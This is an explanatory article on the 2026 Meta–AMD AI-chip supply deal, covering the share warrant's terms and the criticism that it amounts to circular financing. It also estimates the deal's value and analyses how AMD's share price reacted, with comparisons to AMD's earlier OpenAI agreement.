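# The 2026 Meta–AMD chip deal: market reaction and the circular-financing criticism

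## The companies, the deal and the earlier AMD–OpenAI agreement

On 24 February 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, announced that Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, would buy up to 6 gigawatts of its artificial-intelligence chips over about five years. As part of the agreement AMD issued Meta a warrant, a right to buy newly created shares at a fixed price before a set date. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. Fortune (2026) reported that AMD's shares finished the day nearly 9% higher. Critics called the deal circular financing, an arrangement in which a supplier gives money, shares or credit to a customer that buys the supplier's products. AMD had signed an agreement of the same size with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in October 2025, which included a warrant for the same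 number of shares.

### AMD, Nvidia and Meta

AMD sells processors for personal computers, games hardware, industrial equipment and data centres. Its two main lines of data-centre chips are EPYC and Instinct. EPYC chips are central processing units (CPUs), which run general software. Instinct chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games and are now the chips most used to train and run AI models.

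Nvidia got to that market first and still dominated it in early 2026. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, including $16.6 billion from its data-centre business, which covers both EPYC and Instinct. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for its financial year to 25 January 2026, and $193.7 billion of that came from data centres, according to TechRepublic's *The $120 Billion AI Machine* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre sales were nearly twelve times AMD's. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods, was also higher, at 71% against AMD's 50%. The Decoder connects problems in software and networking with AMD's long struggle to catch up. Both matter because a large AI model runs on thousands of GPUs at once, and a fast chip is of limited use without good links to the other chips and code that divides the work among them.

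Meta, like Microsoft, Google and Amazon, is a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres on the largest scale. The other three also rent computing power to other firms. Meta had no such cloud business when it signed with AMD, so it was buying chips for its own apps and AI models. Reuters' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026) calculated that the four companies' combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, would reach at least $630 billion in 2026.

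Meta was already a large Nvidia customer. On 17 February, a week before the AMD announcement, the two companies announced a multiyear agreement for "millions" of Nvidia processors. Nvidia did not disclose its value, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026), but it covers the current Blackwell GPUs, the coming Rubin generation and standalone CPUs that compete with AMD's. Meta (2026) added that it was adopting Nvidia's networking equipment across its data centres. Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026). That share of Nvidia's revenue for the year comes to roughly $19 billion, more than AMD's entire data-centre business took in during 2025. The Next Platform's *Some More Game Theory, This Time On The AMD-Meta Platforms Deal* (2026) guessed that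 the new Nvidia agreement covered 2 million to 3 million GPUs, some of them in other companies' clouds, and was worth $110 billion to $167 billion.

Meta (2026) described the purchase from AMD as part of a "portfolio-based approach" to infrastructure, in which it combines hardware from several partners with its own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Its infrastructure head, Santosh Janardhan, told reporters that Meta was building on a scale that required several chip vendors, and Reuters noted that the company had also held talks with Google about using Google's AI processors. Reuters also collected comments on the day from analysts at two investment platforms. Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell called it standard practice for a big company to avoid over-dependence on one supplier, and Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown said Meta was making sure that a shortage of chips would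 not hold it back.

Gil Luria of the investment bank DA Davidson expected Meta to keep buying most of its GPUs from Nvidia despite the AMD deal. He thought the main loser was Broadcom, which helps Meta develop its in-house chips. The Next Platform estimated, in what it called napkin arithmetic, that AMD could end up with around 40% of Meta's spending on AI processors and Nvidia with around 50%, with the rest going to Meta's own chips and perhaps Google's.

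### The agreement of February 2026

The contracts specify chip quantities in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, enough for about 750,000 homes by Reuters' estimate, and a "gigawatt of chips" is the quantity of chips and related equipment that draws that much. The unit is useful to companies that plan data centres around their power supply, but it does not fix the number of chips, since some models draw more power than others. The Next Platform estimates 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt. The unit does not fix the price either, which is one reason estimates of the deal's value vary so widely.

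For the first gigawatt, AMD (2026) promised to begin shipping a custom Instinct GPU, based on its MI450, in the second half of 2026. Meta's version is tuned for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. The GPUs and a new generation of EPYC CPUs go into Helios, a rack-sized system that AMD and Meta developed together. Later gigawatts would use later generations of Instinct GPUs.

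The customisation costs AMD little. On that morning's investor call (AMD, 2026), the finance chief, Jean Hu, said the chip needed no additional tape-out, the expensive step of sending a finished design to the factory. Lisa Su, the chief executive, said AMD could reuse at least 95% of the underlying software work for other customers.

Meta already ran millions of AMD's EPYC CPUs and hundreds of megawatts of its older Instinct GPUs, and the new deal is legally the eighth amendment to a purchase agreement from May 2023. It is larger than Meta's earlier purchases, but much of it was still only an expectation. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), its notice to the US securities regulator, records a binding commitment by Meta to buy only the first gigawatt. Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked on the call whether Meta had to pay for the remaining five or could opt out. Su replied that the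 agreement ran for five years and 6 gigawatts, that Meta had committed to the first gigawatt, and that AMD had "very good near-term visibility". She did not mention any penalty if Meta stopped after the first gigawatt.

AMD divided the warrant's 160 million shares into batches, or tranches. A tranche vests, meaning that Meta has earned it, when Meta's purchases and AMD's share price both reach set levels. The highest price level is $600, about three times AMD's share price at the time, which Tom's Hardware gave as just below $200. After a tranche vests, Meta must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant and obtain the shares.

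Every share Meta obtains this way is new, so existing shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of the company, an effect called dilution. AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding in October 2025, according to RTÉ. Most news reports refer to a "10% stake" because 160 million shares is 9.9% of that total. Once AMD had issued all the new shares, Meta would hold about 9% of the larger total.

### Why reports gave different values

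AMD never published a total. On the call, Hu cited "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", and Su "double digit billions". Blayne Curtis of the bank Jefferies asked whether Meta's price per gigawatt matched OpenAI's, which he took to be at the lower end of AMD's range, and Su answered with the same phrase. She also declined to give the press a more specific figure, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026).

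Reuters reported that AMD would sell Meta "up to $60 billion" of chips but did not explain how it calculated the figure. Six gigawatts at $10 billion each, the lowest double-digit number of billions, comes to exactly $60 billion. If Reuters calculated it this way, $60 billion is the minimum that the full 6 gigawatts would bring in, not the maximum that "up to" implies.

Other outlets went much higher. Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, wrote for the Associated Press that the agreement could be worth more than $100 billion, and Built In's *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* (2026) repeated a similar figure from the *Wall Street Journal*. The Next Platform set out a calculation that leads to a number of this size. It took the midpoint of its range, 550,000 GPUs per gigawatt, and assumed an average price of $35,000:

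550,000 GPUs × 6 gigawatts = 3.3 million GPUs

3.3 million GPUs × $35,000 = $115.5 billion

That works out to about $19 billion per gigawatt, which fits Su's phrase as well as $10 billion does. Using the low and high ends of the range instead of the midpoint gives a total of $105 billion to $126 billion. For the total to be $60 billion, the average price would have to be about $18,000, roughly half of what The Next Platform assumed. Including racks, networking and storage raises The Next Platform's estimate to $35 billion per gigawatt, or $210 billion for all six, though other suppliers would receive some of that.

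A question from Vivek Arya of Bank of America also supports the higher range. Arya assumed that the deal would earn AMD $30 billion to $35 billion in net income. On sales of $60 billion, AMD would have to keep at least half of its revenue as profit. In 2025 it kept about a fifth, even on its non-GAAP measure, which excludes costs that the company considers unrepresentative. Arya must therefore have assumed far higher sales, and Su did not correct him. More than $100 billion is probably the better estimate for the full 6 gigawatts, although it relies on a price per chip that neither company has confirmed. The one gigawatt that Meta had committed to buy would be worth $10 billion on the lower estimate and about $19 billion on the higher.

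### The OpenAI agreement of October 2025

AMD (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI on 6 October 2025. OpenAI was to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 in the second half of 2026, and Hu expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue". AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out terms that Meta's contract later followed closely: a binding order for the first gigawatt only, a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent, and share-price targets rising to $600 for the last tranche. OpenAI gets the standard MI450, while Meta gets a custom version, and OpenAI's warrant expires in October 2030, four and a half months before Meta's. AMD was also more direct about the warrant's purpose in the earlier document, describing it as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign and as an incentive to buy in volume. Those words do not appear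 in the matching passage of Meta's warrant.

Su told investors in February that the two sets of orders do not overlap, so Meta and OpenAI could in principle buy 12 gigawatts of chips and receive 320 million new shares. Existing shareholders would then own about 84% of AMD. Eight more such deals would give the ten customers about half of the company, not all of it as The Next Platform joked, because the warrants create new shares rather than transfer existing ones.

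Deals of this type were causing unease well before Meta signed one. One worry was whether OpenAI could pay. ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* cited media reports that OpenAI had about $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and had burned through $2.5 billion in cash, and it was unclear how the company would fund an order worth tens of billions. Another worry was that a customer that receives something valuable for buying may buy more than it otherwise would, which makes the supplier's sales a less reliable sign of demand for AI.

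Nvidia drew the same suspicion because it was taking stakes in companies that buy its chips. ABI Research distinguishes this from AMD's approach, which lets the customer acquire part of AMD. This is an equity-for-orders deal, in which the supplier gives the customer its own shares or warrants as the purchases go through.

Meta is a much stronger buyer than OpenAI, and The Next Platform was "pretty sure" that it would have the money to follow through. That eased the worry about payment but made the warrant harder to explain. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS asked Su whether Meta had seen OpenAI's terms and asked for the same, and whether it would have bought the chips without them. Su said the deal had not come about that way, and that the MI450 "would have done well" without the agreement. She said AMD wanted a "transformational" deal that would cover 6 gigawatts in five years and include a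 joint design effort with one of the few companies that build on that scale. But Britzman thought that having to give up a 10% stake suggested AMD "could be struggling to generate organic demand".

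## How the warrant pays Meta for buying chips

Meta committed to buy only the first of the 6 gigawatts, so AMD needed to give it a reason to buy the other five. Under the warrant, Meta gets AMD shares as its purchases grow. It pays one cent for each share, which is the par value and the lowest price the warrant allows. All 160 million shares would cost Meta $1.6 million, so AMD is in effect giving them away in return for orders.

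### What Meta must do to earn the shares

How many shares Meta earns depends first on how many chips it buys. The first tranche vests when AMD has shipped the initial gigawatt of Instinct GPUs, according to the notice AMD filed with the US securities regulator, and the whole warrant can vest only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. EPYC CPUs do not count. Purchases by Meta's affiliates count, as do those by authorised third parties if the chips are solely for Meta's benefit. A cloud company could therefore buy AMD chips and run them only for Meta, and Meta would still earn the shares.

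Each tranche also has its own share-price target. AMD's shares had to rise by about 25% a year to get from about $197 before the announcement to the final target of $600 within the warrant's five years. That target looked far off in February, but the shares closed at $504.80 on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). AMD's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists "stock-performance thresholds" for OpenAI's warrant in addition to the price targets, but no such thresholds for Meta's.

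AMD redacted the warrant's vesting schedule (Exhibit E) and the technical and commercial conditions that Meta must meet between vesting and exercise (Exhibit F), saying that the information is not material and that the company treats it as private or confidential. Outsiders do not know how many tranches there are, how many shares each one holds, what share price the first one requires, or how long AMD's shares must stay at a given price for it to count.

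It is odd to call the tranche schedule immaterial. If the first tranche held 100 million shares and had a price target below $197, Meta could earn most of its stake with the one gigawatt it had already promised to buy. Nothing suggests that AMD agreed to such a lopsided schedule, but the published terms do not rule it out. The exercise conditions could matter just as much. They might be formalities, or they might require Meta to use the chips, which would stop it from ordering hardware only to collect shares.

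AMD (2026) reported in its second-quarter accounts that no shares had vested under either Meta's or OpenAI's warrant by 27 June 2026. AMD was not due to ship the first MI450 systems until after that date.

### Expiry, votes and selling the shares

The warrant expires on 23 February 2031. Any shares that have not vested by then lapse, as do vested shares for which Meta has not met the exercise conditions. These shares lapse earlier if AMD terminates the purchase agreement for cause, such as a breach by Meta. In both cases, the warrant is exercised automatically for any shares Meta was already entitled to claim, so Meta does not lose them.

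The deadline can be extended by 180 days while Meta waits for regulators, but only for shares it has irrevocably decided to claim. US merger law can require a company to notify the antitrust authorities before it acquires a large block of another company's voting shares. AMD and Meta have agreed to cooperate on any such filing, but neither has to sell a business to win approval.

The published terms don't require Meta to return shares if it stops buying. Meta could buy the first gigawatt, claim the first tranche of shares once it had met the other conditions, and let the rest of the warrant lapse.

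Until Meta exercises the warrant, it has no vote at AMD's shareholder meetings and no right to dividends. If AMD paid a dividend, the number of shares under the warrant would increase to compensate. After exercise, Meta would be an ordinary shareholder, with about 9% of the votes if it had earned and kept all the shares. Meta has no protection against AMD issuing shares to other companies, so shares issued under OpenAI's warrant would dilute Meta along with AMD's other shareholders.

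Meta can sell the shares whenever securities law allows, but it needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant to anyone except a company it controls. AMD forbade sales to certain buyers, whose names it blacked out, but the ban does not cover ordinary market sales in which Meta does not know who is buying. A separate agreement obliges AMD to help with large sales. Meta can demand one underwritten public offering if it is expected to raise at least $100 million, and can ask AMD to assist with up to five block trades, at most one per calendar year. AMD pays the registration costs and Meta pays the underwriters' commissions.

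This freedom to sell weakens one of AMD's arguments for the deal. Hu said in the press release that the structure "tightly aligns AMD and Meta around execution and long-term value creation". Meta has a reason to care about AMD's share price while it still has tranches to earn. But if it sold each tranche on receipt, the shares would be close to cash, and after the last sale Meta would have no more interest in AMD's success than any other customer.

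### The tax clause

AMD and Meta described the warrant most plainly in section 15 of the contract, on taxes. They agreed to treat it as creating a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on the chips Meta buys or leases, and not as payment for services or compensation income for Meta. Neither company may take a different position on its US income taxes unless the law requires it.

Meta pays AMD for chips and gets part of the price back in shares, so the chips cost it less than the invoiced price. A customer who pays $100 and receives shares worth $30 has in effect paid $70. The tax clause fits these facts better than the public accounts of the deal. AMD said it had issued the warrant "to further align strategic interests", and Bloomberg reported in its headline that Meta was buying AMD stock. But Meta is not investing in the usual sense, because it pays only $1.6 million for shares worth billions.

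The clause is limited evidence that the warrant is a rebate. It binds the two companies only for income tax, and Meta had a reason to want this wording, because a rebate normally lowers the cost of the goods while compensation is taxable income. It also does not show whether AMD raised the price of the chips to offset the rebate. Still, both companies agreed to the description, and it is difficult to see what else the warrant could be when Meta earns it by buying chips. AMD also records the cost in its accounts, beginning with a $1.1 billion charge for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026 (International Business Times, *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion*, 2026).

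### How large the rebate could be

AMD had 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, according to its annual report for 2025 (AMD, 2026). The full warrant equals 9.8% of that number, or 8.9% of the total once the new shares are included. At $600 each, the new shares would be worth $96 billion. If the full 6 gigawatts cost $60 billion, the lowest estimate, Meta would get back all of its money and $36 billion more. The shares would return 83% of The Next Platform's middle estimate for the GPUs, $115.5 billion, and reduce its assumed price per GPU from $35,000 to about $5,900. They would cover the whole cost at an AMD share price of $375 under the $60 billion estimate, and $722 under the $115.5 billion estimate.

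Meta can claim its shares without paying even the $1.6 million. In a cashless exercise it gives up a few shares to cover the price, and the contract sets the number it receives as:

X = Y(A − B) / A

Here Y is the number of shares Meta is claiming, A is the average market price over the previous five trading days, and B is the exercise price. With the whole warrant and a share price of $600:

X = 160,000,000 × (600 − 0.01) / 600 = 159,997,333 shares

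Meta would give up about 2,667 shares, worth $1.6 million at $600 each. A more conventional warrant would set the exercise price (B) at the market price at signing, which was $197. Under the same formula, Meta would then receive about 107 million shares, worth roughly $64 billion, and would profit only from the rise in AMD's price. The one-cent exercise price gives Meta the full value of each share, including the $197 it was worth before the deal.

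On the investor call, Arya of Bank of America put the cost much lower than $96 billion. He told Su that she was giving away about $30 billion in stock in return for net income he estimated at $30 billion to $35 billion, which looked to him like "an even swap". His $30 billion is close to the value of 160 million shares at that day's price of $197 ($31.5 billion).

Both figures are reasonable, but they measure the warrant's value at different times. The warrant was worth at most $31.5 billion when AMD issued it, and probably a good deal less, because Meta gets the 160 million shares only if it meets every condition. Someone who bought the shares outright in February would own them regardless. The $96 billion is what Meta would hold at the end of the best case, after AMD's price had tripled, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the price AMD agreed to pay in February. But even $31.5 billion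 is 27% of The Next Platform's estimate for the GPUs and more than half of the $60 billion estimate, so AMD may have offered a very large discount.

### Who pays for it

AMD pays no cash under the warrant, but its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. Suppose AMD's shares reach $600 and Meta has earned all the shares the warrant offers. AMD is then worth about $1,074 billion. If the existing shareholders still owned all of it, each of their shares would be worth about $659, so the warrant costs them $59 a share, or $96 billion in total.

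The old shareholders would still have gained about $657 billion, or $403 a share from a starting price of $197. That is around 87% of the total gain, with the remaining 13% going to Meta. Counting Meta's share as a cost to them assumes that AMD would have been worth just as much without the warrant. If Meta would have bought far fewer chips without it, the true cost is smaller, and they might even be better off with the warrant. If Meta would have bought the chips anyway, the old shareholders would have given up the whole $96 billion and received nothing in return.

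AMD could reverse the dilution by buying back as many shares as the warrant covers, but at $600 a share this would cost $96 billion. Its buyback programme had $9.2 billion left in June 2026, enough for about 15 million shares at that price.

Su replied to Arya that the deal was "very accretive" to earnings, meaning it would raise AMD's profit per share. This is very likely true, because profit would nearly double while the number of shares rose by less than a tenth. AMD's non-GAAP profit in 2025 was roughly $7 billion, and Arya's estimate, spread over five years, would add $6 billion to $7 billion a year. But a deal can raise profit per share compared with no deal at all and still be far too generous. Arya was also asking why AMD had to give up a tenth of its equity if the product was so good.

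Meta's agreement to buy chips runs for five years, but a share is a claim on AMD's profits for as long as the company exists, including profits from CPUs and from sales to Meta's competitors. Hu repeated on the call that AMD aimed to earn more than $20 a share annually within three to five years. At $20 a share, Meta's 160 million shares would represent $3.2 billion of profit a year, whether or not Meta was still buying AMD's chips.

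### Whether Meta has a reason to order more

The price targets protect AMD's shareholders from paying the full rebate if their own shares don't rise. If Meta bought all 6 gigawatts but AMD's share price never reached $600, Meta would not receive the last tranche. Su emphasized this on the call, describing the warrant as "a very aligned incentive structure" in which AMD's shareholders gain first and Meta shares in those gains.

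The protection is incomplete. A general boom in AI shares could lift AMD's share price past its targets even if AMD did no better than its competitors. Meta's orders can also push up the price, so Meta can help cause the rise it needs. Once Meta has its shares, the published terms do not require it to return any if the price falls.

How much Meta gains from buying another gigawatt depends heavily on AMD's share price. The schedule is secret, but if AMD had divided the warrant equally, Meta would earn 26.7 million shares per gigawatt. The table compares the value of those shares with the low estimate of $10 billion per gigawatt and with The Next Platform's figure of about $19.25 billion for the GPUs. It assumes that AMD's share price has met the relevant target.

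| AMD share price | Value of shares earned per gigawatt | Share of a $10 billion price | Share of a $19.25 billion price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5.3 billion | 53% | 28% |
| $400 | $10.7 billion | 107% | 55% |
| $600 | $16.0 billion | 160% | 83% |

An ordinary volume discount is a fixed percentage, but the discount from the warrant grows as AMD prospers, so AMD would give its largest discounts when it least needed to. If the share price is below the target for a tranche, buying another gigawatt earns Meta no shares immediately, although the purchase still counts if the price rises later. Once the price is above the target, the purchase is the main remaining condition for receiving the shares, which gives Meta a strong incentive to order.

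If Meta has bought 5 gigawatts and AMD trades at $600, the sixth gigawatt would bring in shares worth $16 billion on the equal split. If the GPUs cost $10 billion, Meta would gain $6 billion from the order before using them. If they cost $19.25 billion, its net cost would be $3.25 billion. In both cases, the order is weak evidence of how useful Meta expects the chips to be.

Chips are only part of the expense, though. The Next Platform put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, including racks, networking and storage but not the building or electricity. After a $16 billion rebate, the sixth gigawatt would still cost Meta at least $19 billion, which it is unlikely to spend on equipment it doesn't need. Meta could avoid the other expenses by buying the chips and not installing them, but the exercise conditions are secret, so it is unclear whether they prevent this.

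More plausibly, the warrant leads Meta to buy chips from AMD that it would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Meta needs buildings and power for either company's chips, but it earns AMD shares only by buying AMD's. The warrant would then shift orders between suppliers without adding much to the total. Meta might also order sooner than it needs to, because it loses any shares it has not earned by February 2031.

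AMD has a reason to pay for such a shift. Su argued that a customer of Meta's size would bring "ecosystem maturity, software maturity" along with the revenue. If Meta's engineers improve the software for AMD's chips, the chips could become easier to sell to customers who receive no warrant. Arya wondered whether every MI450 customer would now ask for the same terms, and Su replied that not every customer was as large as Meta. Her argument depends on Meta being an exception. If the next large buyers also demand shares, AMD will have to keep paying customers to buy its chips, even after paying Meta to help open the market.

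### Lisa Su's own $600 target

Su also stands to gain if AMD's share price rises. On 11 February 2026, twelve days before AMD issued Meta's warrant, AMD's board approved a special share award for her with a target value of $75 million. The terms are in AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 17 February. She receives nothing unless the share price grows substantially, and the highest of the four price hurdles is $600.

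The other three hurdles require growth of 10%, 15% and 17.5% a year for five years. From a starting price of $200, they would be about $320, $400 and $450, so the last step, to $600, is the largest. Su earns half the target number of shares at the lowest hurdle and twice the target at $600. If the board converted the $75 million into shares at $200 each, the target would be 375,000 shares and the maximum 750,000, worth $450 million at $600. The final hurdle would account for $112.5 million of that. It must be reached by 15 March 2031, twenty days after Meta's warrant expires.

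The overlap gives Su a personal interest in deals that raise AMD's share price, and she told investors that this deal was good for them. But an overgenerous warrant would hurt her as it would any other shareholder, because her hurdles are prices per share and dilution lowers the price of each share. She could still benefit if investors welcomed a deal at first and recognised its cost only later. The board limited that risk by using the average closing price over 90 trading days and by holding back any shares she earns for at least three years.

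There is no sign that AMD chose Meta's price target to suit her award. The $600 figure was already in OpenAI's warrant in October 2025, four months before the board approved the award. The board said it considered AMD's record share price of $267.08 and the growth of other large companies' shares when it set the hurdles, but it did not say why it chose $600.

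## What AMD's shares did on 24 February, and why

AMD's shares closed at $196.60 on Monday 23 February. The company announced the Meta deal the next morning, before the US stock market opened. In pre-market trading, which has far fewer buyers and sellers than the main session, the shares rose more than 14%, according to *AMD Stock Soars Pre-Market After Meta Expands Multi-Year AI Chip Partnership* (Jain, 2026). About half of that gain was gone by 11:30 a.m. in New York, when the Associated Press (2026) put the rise at 7.3%. An hour later it was 9.1%, according to AM 590 The Answer's *US stocks rebound after getting a reminder of AI's potential upsides*. The shares peaked at about $216.71, 10.2% above Monday's close, and finished the day at $213.84. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gives the day's gain as $17.24, or 8.77%.

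A rise of "more than 10%" is therefore correct for the day's peak but not for the close. Other reports gave figures from other moments. *Meta deal ‘wildly concerning’ for AMD stock, says Rick Heitzmann* (Khan, 2026) reported a rally of nearly 10%, SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026) rounded down to 8%, and the Cyprus Mail reported a rise of more than 6%. Investors traded 79.8 million AMD shares, more than twice the three-month daily average of 36.2 million, according to *Stock Market Today, Feb. 24*.

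### The rest of the market

Most shares rose that day. The day before, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had fallen 1% because investors feared that AI would make many businesses obsolete, and IBM had its worst day since 2000. *The AI love-hate trade roars* (Choe, 2026) described the AMD deal as a reminder that the AI boom might also have an upside. Other news also helped the recovery. The AI company Anthropic announced new business tools, developed with partners that included software and data companies whose shares investors had been selling, and some of those shares jumped. Some investors may also have been buying because prices had fallen. In *Wall Street bounces back, ending higher on renewed tech vigor* (Reuters, 2026), a wealth manager said he was seeing "a little bit of a buy on the dip".

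The S&P 500 closed 0.77% higher and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite gained 1.05%. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the usual benchmark for chip shares, rose 1.5%. Nvidia gained 0.68%. Intel, AMD's main rival in CPUs, rose 5.71%, but its investment in the chip start-up SambaNova was also in the news that day.

Meta's shares rose only 0.32%, less than the market. The company had received a warrant for shares worth $31.5 billion at Monday's price, about 2% of Meta's market value of roughly $1.6 trillion. If investors had seen those shares as a gift, Meta should have beaten the market by about 2 percentage points. They may have doubted that Meta would earn many of the shares, or assumed that AMD had raised its chip prices to pay for them. Other influences on Meta's share price that day could also have hidden a 2% gain.

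### How much of the rise came from the deal

Financial economists separate the effect of an announcement from the general movement of the market with a method called an event study. They estimate what the share would have done on an ordinary day, given what the market did, and subtract that from what it actually did:

abnormal return = AMD's return − (β × the benchmark's return)

Beta (β) measures how strongly a share usually follows the benchmark. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the benchmark rises 1%. A full study would estimate β from several months of daily prices before the announcement and allow for any average daily gain unrelated to the market. On 24 February the benchmarks moved so little that the exact β makes little difference. The table uses several plausible values.

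| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Assumed β | AMD's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.77% | 1 | 8.0% |
| S&P 500 | 0.77% | 2 | 7.2% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 1.5% | 1 | 7.3% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 1.5% | 1.5 | 6.5% |

The deal probably accounts for about 7 points of AMD's 8.77% rise. The chip index is the better benchmark because it reflects news about the industry, but subtracting its 1.5% return slightly understates the deal's effect. AMD is a member of the index, so part of the index's rise was AMD's own jump. If AMD made up 5% of the index, it contributed about 0.4 points of the 1.5, and the other members rose by only 1.1% on average. The deal may also have lifted other chip shares by making investors more confident about spending on AI.

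A larger uncertainty is that AMD's price moves a lot even without major news. NYU Stern's V-Lab's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc Spline-GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026) estimated the shares' volatility in mid-February at 66% a year, or about 4.2% on a typical day. Options Analysis Suite's *AMD Options History* (2026) shows that option prices on 23 February implied 58% a year, or 3.7% a day. The rise on 24 February was a little over twice a typical day's move. Its size and timing, along with the heavy trading, leave little doubt that the deal pushed the price up, but the deal's effect could easily have been a few percentage points more or less than 7.

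One day's trading also shows only how investors changed their minds, and they had little time and incomplete information. AMD had not disclosed the price of the chips or the conditions for most of the warrant. Nvidia was due to report quarterly results after the market closed on Wednesday 25 February, and those results would affect estimates of AI demand for every chip company. AMD's share price after Wednesday evening therefore reflects the reaction to Nvidia as well as any change in investors' views of the Meta deal.

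### The $28 billion gain and the $34 billion of shares

AMD had about 1.63 billion shares, so a rise of $17.24 per share added $28.1 billion to its market value. At the closing price of $213.84, the 160 million shares under Meta's warrant would be worth $34.2 billion. The difference between these figures does not mean that AMD gave away $6 billion more than its shareholders gained.

That evening, Meta still had to meet the warrant's conditions before it could own the $34.2 billion of shares. A tranche that requires a share price of $600, almost three times the closing price, is worth less than the same number of shares held outright.

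The subtraction would also count the warrant twice. AMD published the number of shares and the $600 target on the morning of the announcement, so investors who bought at $213.84 already knew that Meta might dilute them. The $28.1 billion is what they thought the deal was worth to existing shareholders after that cost, plus the effect of the general rise in the market. Without the market effect, the gain was about $23 billion. If investors valued the warrant at, say, $15 billion, they must have valued the rest of the deal at about $38 billion:

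value of the deal before the warrant = $23 billion + $15 billion = $38 billion

The warrant could not have been worth more than the shares themselves, so on this reasoning investors valued the deal, before subtracting the warrant's value, at between $23 billion and $57 billion. Meta had committed to buy only one gigawatt, and Arya of Bank of America estimated net income of about $6 billion per gigawatt, according to Benzinga's *AMD Strikes $100 Billion Blow To Nvidia* (2026). The committed gigawatt alone would not justify even the low end of the range, so investors must have expected Meta to buy most of the other five, or expected the deal to help AMD win other customers.

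### Analysts' valuations

Several analysts raised their estimates by more than the market did. The research firm Morningstar raised its fair value, an estimate of a share's long-run worth, from $270 to $300. In *AMD: Meta Agrees to Be the Firm's Second Large AI Customer*, it attributed the change to higher expected GPU sales, partly offset by possible dilution. The extra $30 a share comes to $49 billion across the company, above the $28 billion that AMD gained on the day. Morningstar thought the market price was too low because investors were pessimistic about OpenAI's expansion, and it welcomed the Meta deal partly because AMD would depend less on one customer. Its forecast did not assume that both customers would take their full 6 gigawatts by 2030.

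James Schneider of Goldman Sachs also raised his price target by $30, from $210 to $240, but kept a neutral rating. He was worried about AMD's exposure to OpenAI and its high operating costs, and wanted to know more about when Meta and OpenAI would install the chips. Arya had suggested on the investor call that the stock and the profits were an even swap, but he was more favourable in his note to clients. He kept his buy rating and $280 target, arguing that shareholders would still come out well ahead if AMD's price rose far enough for Meta to earn all the stock. *AMD AI Roadmap 'Receipts' Are In* (Mishra, 2026) reports that an analyst at the brokerage Rosenblatt, at the optimistic end, saw room for a 40% rise.

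Harlan Sur of JPMorgan stayed neutral. He expected the deal to bring in $90 billion to $100 billion of revenue from 2027 to 2030. He valued the warrant at $30 billion to $100 billion, which runs roughly from what its shares were worth that day to what they would be worth at $600 each. He also warned that pricing adjustments could lower AMD's gross margin on sales to Meta by 2 to 4 percentage points. On the revenue he expected, that is at most $4 billion, so his margin forecast can include only a small part of the warrant's possible cost.

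Beatriz Valle of the research firm GlobalData thought the Meta agreement mattered more than OpenAI's, despite the similar terms. She told Verdict (2026) that it "carries more weight in terms of long-term roadmap advancements", because Meta was betting on several generations of AMD's chips and its size would help AMD's software mature, as Su had also argued. But her comparison depends on Meta buying the later generations, and the binding order covers only the first.

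Britzman suggested that AMD lacked organic demand, meaning orders that customers would place without getting shares in return. This is the most serious objection to the optimistic valuations. Buyers were competing for scarce AI chips in early 2026, so if AMD had to offer a tenth of its equity to sell its chips, customers may have considered them riskier or clearly worse than Nvidia's.

Some of the demand was organic, however. Meta had already installed hundreds of megawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs before it received a warrant. Expanding to 6 gigawatts meant relying on a new chip and rack system that AMD had not yet shipped, and a customer might reasonably want compensation for that risk even if it liked the product. Britzman himself called the order a vote of confidence in AMD's next generation of hardware. The warrant suggests that Meta would not have ordered as much at full price, or at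 least that AMD was unwilling to test whether it would, but it doesn't show that Meta would have ordered nothing.

### Why the OpenAI deal moved the shares more

AMD's shares rose much further on 6 October 2025, when the company announced its agreement with OpenAI. For October, the table's market figures come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) and AMD's prices from Stock Alarm's *Historical Prices* (2025).

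| | OpenAI deal, 6 October 2025 | Meta deal, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's previous close | $164.67 | $196.60 |
| Day's high | $226.71 (+37.7%) | $216.71 (+10.2%) |
| Close | $203.71 (+23.7%) | $213.84 (+8.8%) |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +2.9% | +1.5% |
| Nvidia | −1.1% | +0.7% |
| AMD shares traded | 249 million | 80 million |
| Gain in AMD's market value | $63 billion | $28 billion |

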